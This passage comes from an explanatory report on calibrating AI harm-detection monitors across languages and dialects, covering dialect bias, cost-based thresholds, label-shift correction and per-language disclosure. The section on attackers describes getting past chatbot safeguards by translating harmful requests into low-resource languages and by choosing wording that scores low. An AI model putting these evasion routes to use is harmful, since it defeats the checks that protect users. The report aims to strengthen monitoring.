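Training on the hardest tweets reduced false flags on the dialect, but the gap in flag rates between author groups barely fell, from 5.4 to 5.3 points. Changing the labels reduced it to 3.7. A method can therefore reduce false flags on a dialect without helping the people most associated with it, who also write in other ways. The author figures don't show how much of the remaining gap is error, because nobody had labelled those tweets for toxicity.

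Zhou and colleagues warn against using their relabelling method in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English, and the classifier that judged the rewritten tweets had learned from the same flawed labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. The experiment is still good evidence that the labels are a large part of the problem. The researchers recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect to label tweets.

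Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, added a specialised classifier instead. A general classifier scores every tweet. If it flags one that a dialect detector identifies as African American English, a second classifier makes the final decision. This second classifier, whose training included many unlabelled tweets by African American authors, can only remove flags, so false flags on the dialect can't increase, but the number of missed toxic tweets can.

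Adding the second classifier lowered the dialect's false-positive rate from 22.9% to 18.3% on one collection. The test data contained only about 17 harmless tweets in the dialect, so the improvement, averaged over ten training runs, is less than one tweet. On a larger pool of four collections, the system still flagged tweets in the dialect 2.8 times as often as tweets in standard American English, almost the same ratio as without the second classifier.

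Halevy and colleagues read 17 dialect tweets that the system still appeared to misclassify and judged that annotators had mislabelled six of them. Five of the six were harmless tweets labelled as toxic. An evaluation that relies on such labels will count some of the system's improvements as errors.

In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025, originally written in 2020), Iftimie and Zinn found that simple techniques could reduce the disparity between dialects, but that success depended heavily on how they built the training set. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) trains a single model on dialect and social bias as related tasks.

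### Languages other than English

No study appears to have tested multicalibration on harm detection in several languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers methods from translating messages before scoring them to reading a model's internal activations, and describes multilingual detection as less mature than detection in English.

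The closest evidence is on ordinary recalibration. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that widely used multilingual models were badly calibrated in low-resource languages for which they had no training examples, but that their calibration could be improved substantially. It discusses hate speech detection as a use for calibrated scores but does not test it. In the 2026 comparison of 14 languages, separate temperatures helped modestly. They included corrections for Arabic and Hindi but none for smaller groups, such as romanised Hindi or insults in Arabic, where multicalibration would need to show a benefit.

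## Designing a deployed monitor for many languages and dialects

No published study has tested multicalibration on harm detection in several languages, so a company has to choose its own corrections and check them on its own traffic. A hypothetical chatbot company, whose figures are all invented, uses one monitor for requests in English, Indonesian and Yoruba. Indonesian has a moderate amount of training text and Yoruba has very little. The company receives 100,000 requests a day, and an audit of its monitor finds the following.

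| Language | Requests a day | Harmful share | AUC | Harmful share at a score of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 1% | 0.95 | 10% |
| Indonesian | 9,000 | 1% | 0.94 | 4% |
| Yoruba | 1,000 | 2% | 0.54 | 2% |

The English scores are accurate and the Indonesian ones are too high. The Yoruba scores carry almost no information about harm.

### Thresholds from costs

The company decides that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, so it gives a miss a weight of 9 and a wrongful block a weight of 1. As before, the threshold is the weight of a wrongful block divided by the sum of the two weights, which is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

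Correct decisions can have costs too. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a threshold that includes them:

$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}-c_{TN}}{(c_{FP}-c_{TN})+(c_{FN}-c_{TP})},$$

where the four costs are for a wrongful block ($FP$), a correct pass ($TN$), a miss ($FN$) and a correct block ($TP$). If every block, right or wrong, costs the company an extra 0.5 in handling appeals, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1.5/(1.5 + 8.5) = 0.15.

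At a threshold of 0.1, nine in ten of the requests that only just reach it are harmless. Elkan similarly describes a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A platform makes this mistake if it counts the users it loses through wrongful blocks but ignores those who leave because of abuse it missed.

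The monitor can also send a request to human review. Suppose each review carries a loss of $r$ and reviewers are always right. If a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, the expected loss is $9p$ for letting it through and $1-p$ for blocking it. When $r < 0.9$, letting it through has the lowest expected loss if $9p < r$, blocking does if $1-p < r$, and review does in between.

| Cost of a review | Let through below | Block above |
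|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 or more | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If few reviewers read a language, each review takes time that another request needed, which effectively raises the penalty for sending a request to review. When that penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the monitor blocks requests scored between 0.50 and 0.80 and lets through those scored between 0.02 and 0.06, all of which a person would otherwise have checked. A shortage of reviewers therefore causes more wrongful blocks and more missed harm, even when every score is accurate.

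These thresholds apply to real probabilities, so they work only if the scores are calibrated in each language. Of 1,000 Indonesian requests that score 0.10, 40 are harmful. Blocking them all results in a loss of 960 and letting them all through results in a loss of 360, yet the company's rule treats the two as equal. If the monitor overstates the odds of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) for Indonesian requests by the same factor at every score, the right threshold for them is a raw score of about 0.23.

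Scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a threshold of 0.1 works as long as cases scoring above it have a real risk above 0.1 and cases scoring below it have a real risk below 0.1. A monitor that also uses human review must meet this condition at both of its thresholds, here 0.02 and 0.80. If the share of harmful traffic may change, the scores have to be accurate over a wider range.

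### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Audit result for a language | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Wrong rate of harm at a given score, good AUC | Recalibrate that language |
| Right on average, but wrong in different directions for its dialects or scripts | Multicalibration, with dialect and script among the features |
| Low AUC, although speakers can tell harmful from harmless | New training data, translation before scoring, or reviewers who speak the language |
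| Low AUC, and speakers can't tell either | More context, such as the rest of the conversation |
| Scores match the labels, but speakers reject the labels | New labels, before any recalibration |

Indonesian belongs in the first row. Subtracting about 1 from the log-odds of every Indonesian score turns 0.10 into 0.04 and 0.23 into 0.10. To estimate this shift, the company should label requests that score near its thresholds. Labeling a thousand requests with a real risk near 10% would estimate the correction to the odds within about a quarter. A thousand random requests would include only about ten harmful ones and leave the correction uncertain by a factor of nearly two. Choosing requests by their score doesn't bias the estimate, because recalibration compares outcomes among requests with the same score.

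If Indonesian requests with a lot of regional slang need a different correction from formal ones, the company can try multicalibration. This will probably help little for a language or dialect with only a few hundred labels, so a single shift for the whole language is safer in that case.

Recalibration can't rescue the Yoruba scores. Suppose the monitor does as badly in Yoruba as PolyGuard did in romanised Hindi, where it flagged 60.0% of implicit hate and 56.7% of harmless sentences in the test by Sabadin and colleagues. If 2% of requests are harmful, the accurate score is

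$$\frac{0.02\times 0.600}{0.02\times 0.600+0.98\times 0.567} = 0.021$$

for a flagged request and 0.019 for any other. Recalibration has moved every score almost to the base rate. With a review cost of 0.2, the threshold for review is 0.022, so the monitor lets every request through. If 3% of requests were harmful, the two scores would be 0.032 and 0.028, and all 1,000 requests a day would go to reviewers.

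Better training data is the most thorough way to improve the monitor in Yoruba, but it takes time. The data should include both harmless and harmful requests from Yoruba speakers, or the monitor may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of harm.

Translating requests into English before scoring them is quicker, but the HaloGuard team found that translation models can refuse to translate harmful text, garble Yoruba or turn slang into polite prose. If the monitor receives "I can't help with that" in place of a threat, it will probably give the request a low score. The company should detect failed translations and send the originals to a Yoruba speaker.

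The company can test whether translation helps by scoring 200 harmful and 200 harmless Yoruba requests, both in the original and in translation, and comparing the AUCs. With that many requests, an AUC has a margin of error of about 0.04 to 0.06, small enough to distinguish 0.54 from 0.80. Native speakers should write the requests, because text translated from English is easier to translate back.

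Until one of these remedies works, people have to decide the difficult cases. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them, instead of acting on those cases automatically. They also warn against treating a lack of flags in a barely supported language as evidence that nothing harmful happened.

### When the share of harmful requests changes

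Suppose the company has corrected its Indonesian scores, and the harmful share of Indonesian traffic then rises from 1% to 10%. The scores are now too low. If $\pi$ is the old share and $\pi'$ the new one, the corrected score is

$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}+(1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}.$$

Of every 100 requests that scored 0.05 before the change, 5 were harmful. Harmful requests are now ten times as common in Indonesian traffic, so the 5 become 50. Harmless requests have fallen from 99% of traffic to 90%, so the 95 become about 86. The accurate score is now 50/136, or about 0.37.

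The formula multiplies the odds by a constant. Here it is (0.10/0.90)/(0.01/0.99) = 11, which gives:

| Old score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 |

A company that blocks requests at a risk of 0.1 should now block at an uncorrected score of 0.01. If it keeps blocking at an uncorrected score of 0.1, it will let through requests with a real risk of up to 55%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even a classifier that makes the best possible use of the old data needs the correction.

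Elkan proves the formula assuming that only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests change, and that each kind of request still resembles earlier requests of that kind. Multicalibrated scores stay accurate under a different assumption, that requests with the same features are as likely to be harmful as before. When the base rate rises in the way Elkan assumes, requests with the same features become more likely to be harmful, so multicalibrated scores still need the correction.

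The new share is usually unknown. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabelled cases:

1. Start with the old share.
2. Correct all the new scores with the formula, using the current estimate of the share.
3. Take the average corrected score as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

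Suppose the monitor gives a high score to 70% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. When 1% of requests are harmful, the probability of harm is 0.59 for requests with a high score and 0.003 for the rest. If the harmful share then rises to 10%, successive estimates of it go from 1% to 4.6%, 7.8%, 9.2% and 9.7%, and then settle at 10%.

Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with equal numbers of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases in which one class made up 10%. Their method estimated that share at 14.7% on average, and correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. They also describe a statistical test for whether the share has changed. It detected the change in all ten runs at each altered share and gave no false alarms in ten runs when the share stayed the same. However, the smallest change they tried was 10 percentage points,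 and moderators would want to notice a rise from 1% to 2%.

The method needs scores that were calibrated before the change. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) notes that modern neural networks don't meet this condition, but finds that the method works very well once the scores are suitably calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also says that over-confident scores need calibrating first.

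The estimated share of harmful traffic can also rise when the true share has not. For example, a festival may prompt many harmless requests that contain identity words, and the estimate will rise if the monitor scores them too high. Adjusting the scores to match the estimate would then block even more harmless requests. When the estimate rises, a company should label a random sample of requests and adjust the scores only if the labels confirm the rise.

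The share should be estimated, and the scores corrected, separately for each language. When the share in Indonesian traffic rises to 10%, the share over all traffic rises only from about 1% to 1.9%. A correction based on the overall share would be far too small for Indonesian and would needlessly raise the English scores.

### Attackers who choose the weakest language

A base rate can rise this quickly when attackers send the same harmful request in several languages and keep using whichever one gets past the monitor. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past a chatbot's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. They also cite a 2024 study which found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to get harmful replies, even when users weren't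 trying to attack the chatbot. Both studies tested the refusals of older chatbots rather than separate monitors, so the figures for a current system may be quite different.

A small attack can greatly change the base rate of harmful requests in a language with little traffic. The rise from 1% to 10% in Indonesian takes about 900 extra harmful requests a day. In English, the same 900 would raise the base rate only from 1% to 2%.

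A monitor's average miss rate understates the risk from attackers who can choose which language to use. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of harmful requests in English, 15% in Indonesian and 60% in Yoruba. On ordinary traffic it misses 7% overall, because most harmful requests are in English, but an attacker who writes in Yoruba evades it 60% of the time.

Attackers also choose their wording, which breaks the assumption behind the correction formula. Suppose 10,000 ordinary requests score 0.01, and 100 of them are harmful. Attackers then find a wording that scores 0.01 and send 500 more harmful requests. Of the 10,500 requests, 600 are now harmful, or 5.7%, which is nearly six times the rate the score implies. The method of Saerens and colleagues would probably fail to detect this, because the attackers' requests score no higher than ordinary traffic. Scores calibrated on past requests may therefore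 not be accurate for requests designed to score low.

The company therefore needs a separate attack test in each language, in which skilled speakers and automated tools try to get harmful requests past the monitor. It should judge the system by its result in the worst language. If that result is unacceptable, the company can limit what the chatbot does in that language, for example by having a less capable model answer questions on dangerous subjects. This protects possible victims but gives ordinary Yoruba speakers worse service, so the company should lift the limits once the monitor works in Yoruba.

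### Separate thresholds and inferred groups

Once scores are accurate in every language, thresholds should differ between languages only where the harm from errors differs. During an ethnic conflict, missing a call for violence in one of the languages involved may be 19 times as bad as a wrongful block, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. If speakers of another language have no working appeals process, a wrongful block might be twice as bad as elsewhere. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a wrongful block elsewhere, the threshold for that language would be 2/(2 + 9) = 0.18.

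A separate threshold can also replace recalibration. Blocking Indonesian requests at a raw score of 0.23 has the same effect as correcting the scores and blocking at 0.10. Elkan recommends finding a threshold by experiment for classifiers that rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. But each threshold suits only one weighting of false positives against false negatives. A company with separate thresholds for review and blocking, or with customers who set their own, would have to find each one separately, so correcting the scores is usually simpler.

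Some companies may want equal error rates instead, which generally means applying different standards to groups whose base rates differ. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) presents a method that works even when software can only estimate which group a case belongs to. For each possible decision, the method takes the expected loss and adds each group's adjustment, weighted by the probability that the case belongs to that group. If a request has a 70% chance of being in a certain dialect, the method adds 70% of that dialect's adjustment.

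Xian and Zhao's method guarantees fairness only if its guesses about groups are multicalibrated. To equalise false-positive rates, the software also has to estimate how likely a request is to be both in the dialect and harmless, so the method still depends on good labels. If annotators misread the dialect, the method will equalise the wrong error rates.

Dialect is a poor proxy for race, since reducing false flags on African American English can leave the gap between Black and white authors almost unchanged. A more lenient threshold for the dialect could also make it easier for people to abuse Black users by imitating it.

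EU law also limits such inferences. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that the regulation's protection of sensitive data extends to data that reveal such facts indirectly, so a stored guess at a user's race based on how they write would probably be covered. Detecting the language of a single message is less intrusive. But the Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to have due regard to Charter rights when they enforce their rules, so a company would need a good reason to set a stricter threshold for Indonesian messages.

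The company can avoid most of these problems by using language, script and dialect features only to score the current message, without keeping a profile of the user. To check whether error rates differ by race, it can ask volunteers to state their race and agree to have their messages audited. Volunteers won't be typical of all users, but their own answers are more reliable than guesses based on dialect.

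### Review queues and drift

If all 1,000 Yoruba requests a day went to review and the company's one Yoruba reviewer could check 200, the classifier's scores would be of little use for choosing them. A random 200 would include about 6 of the 30 harmful requests, and the 200 with the highest scores would include only slightly more, because the classifier's AUC is 0.54. User reports and the severity of the possible harm are better ways to choose until the company hires more reviewers. Even with a good classifier, sending uncertain cases to people tends to help some groups less than others, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the decisions the classifier was confident about.

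Miscalibration can also put requests in the wrong order when several languages share a review queue. If the classifier scores Indonesian requests higher than equally risky English ones, reviewers who read both languages and take the highest scores first will see the Indonesian requests first until the company corrects the scores.

*Bandits for Online Calibration*, a 2022 workshop paper, describes how Meta combined many risk models into one score that ranked content for human review. Each model's reliability changed as the types of violations changed. Meta therefore used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that makes choices based on the current situation and learns from the results, to keep recalibrating the models so that the more reliable ones counted for more. This raised Meta's main measure of moderation effectiveness by 13%.

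That is an overall gain, so it could have come mostly from widely spoken languages. Such a system usually learns only from reviewed content, so it learns little about languages with few reviewers. Meta has since handed much of its reviewing to language models. If a company recalibrates a classifier on a language model's labels, and both mislabel Yoruba content in the same way, the errors will remain even though the scores look accurate.

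The three-language company could start with simpler checks, run separately for each language:

- Each day, compare the average score, the share of requests above each threshold and the estimated share of harmful traffic with their usual ranges.
- Each month, have speakers label a random sample of requests, including some that the monitor let through.
- Whenever the monitor, the chatbot, the translation model or the language detector changes, run the full set of tests again before using the old corrections.

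The daily checks will be of little use for Yoruba, because the classifier's near-chance scores barely change when the level of harm does. Monitoring in Yoruba has to rely mostly on the labelled sample.

### What AI developers disclose by language

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer does any of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is a detailed example of what a developer publishes. In one set of tests, Anthropic sent the model harmful and harmless requests on 16 subjects in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. In the consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

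Each figure combines all seven languages. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, the 5.33% failure rate without a system prompt could in principle come entirely from one language with a failure rate of 37%. The failures may be spread far more evenly than that, but the combined figure can't show whether they are. None of the seven languages is low-resource.

The tests also measured the model's own behaviour, without the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. The card covers the cybersecurity classifiers separately. They caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test and blocked less defensive work than the classifiers for Fable 5. Anthropic gives these results by type of request, not by language. Another part of the card covers the model's capability in multilingual tests.

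The published figures for false alarms are just as broad. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that safeguards are triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If a language accounts for 1% of sessions, safeguards could be triggered in every one of them and add only one percentage point to that average. The 85% fall in diverted biology requests that Anthropic reported in August is also a single figure for all users. Anthropic has released a newer version since it published the 5% figure, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

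The Digital Services Act leads Meta to publish more figures by language, but the Act's language rule doesn't cover OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google's YouTube reports figures by country.

Developers of guard models sometimes publish the most useful tables, but they often leave those results out of their summaries. *HaloGuard 1.0* opens with an average false-positive rate of 4.3% for its smaller model, so an Indian company that read only the summary would miss the 68.5% rate for Hindi.

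### What to log, test and publish

The company should log, for each request:

- the detected language and script, with the detector's confidence
- the raw score, the corrected score and the thresholds in force
- the versions of the monitor, the correction, the chatbot and any translation model
- the action taken, and the result of any review or appeal
- whether a reviewer saw the request because of its score, a report or a random draw, and the probability of that draw.

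The log contains private speech, so the company should delete the text after a fixed period and keep only the scores and verdicts longer. It should not record a guess at the user's race.

It should test, in each language and for each type of harm:

- at least 200 harmless and 200 harmful messages that native speakers wrote or checked, including mixed-language and romanised text where people write that way
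- the real rate of harm in narrow ranges of scores around each threshold
- the AUC, compared with how well native speakers separate the same messages
- the miss rate against people and programs that are trying to get past the monitor.

The company should keep these messages out of its training data and replace them regularly. It should also record who labelled them, what connection the labellers have to the community, and how they settled disagreements, as Sabadin and colleagues recommend.

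It should publish, for each language:

- the false-positive rate and the miss rate, with margins of error and the number of cases
- average scores and observed rates of harm in several score ranges
- how many reviewers read the language, and how long appeals take
- which languages the monitor does not yet handle adequately.

The last item could point attackers to the weakest language, but they can already find it by trial and error. Ordinary speakers and business customers have no easy way to learn how poorly the monitor protects them. The company could give regulators the results of the attack tests first and publish them after it has fixed the worst failures. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to make companies report performance by language in the risk assessments they must already produce under the Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, which would also cover failures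 that a company would prefer not to publish.
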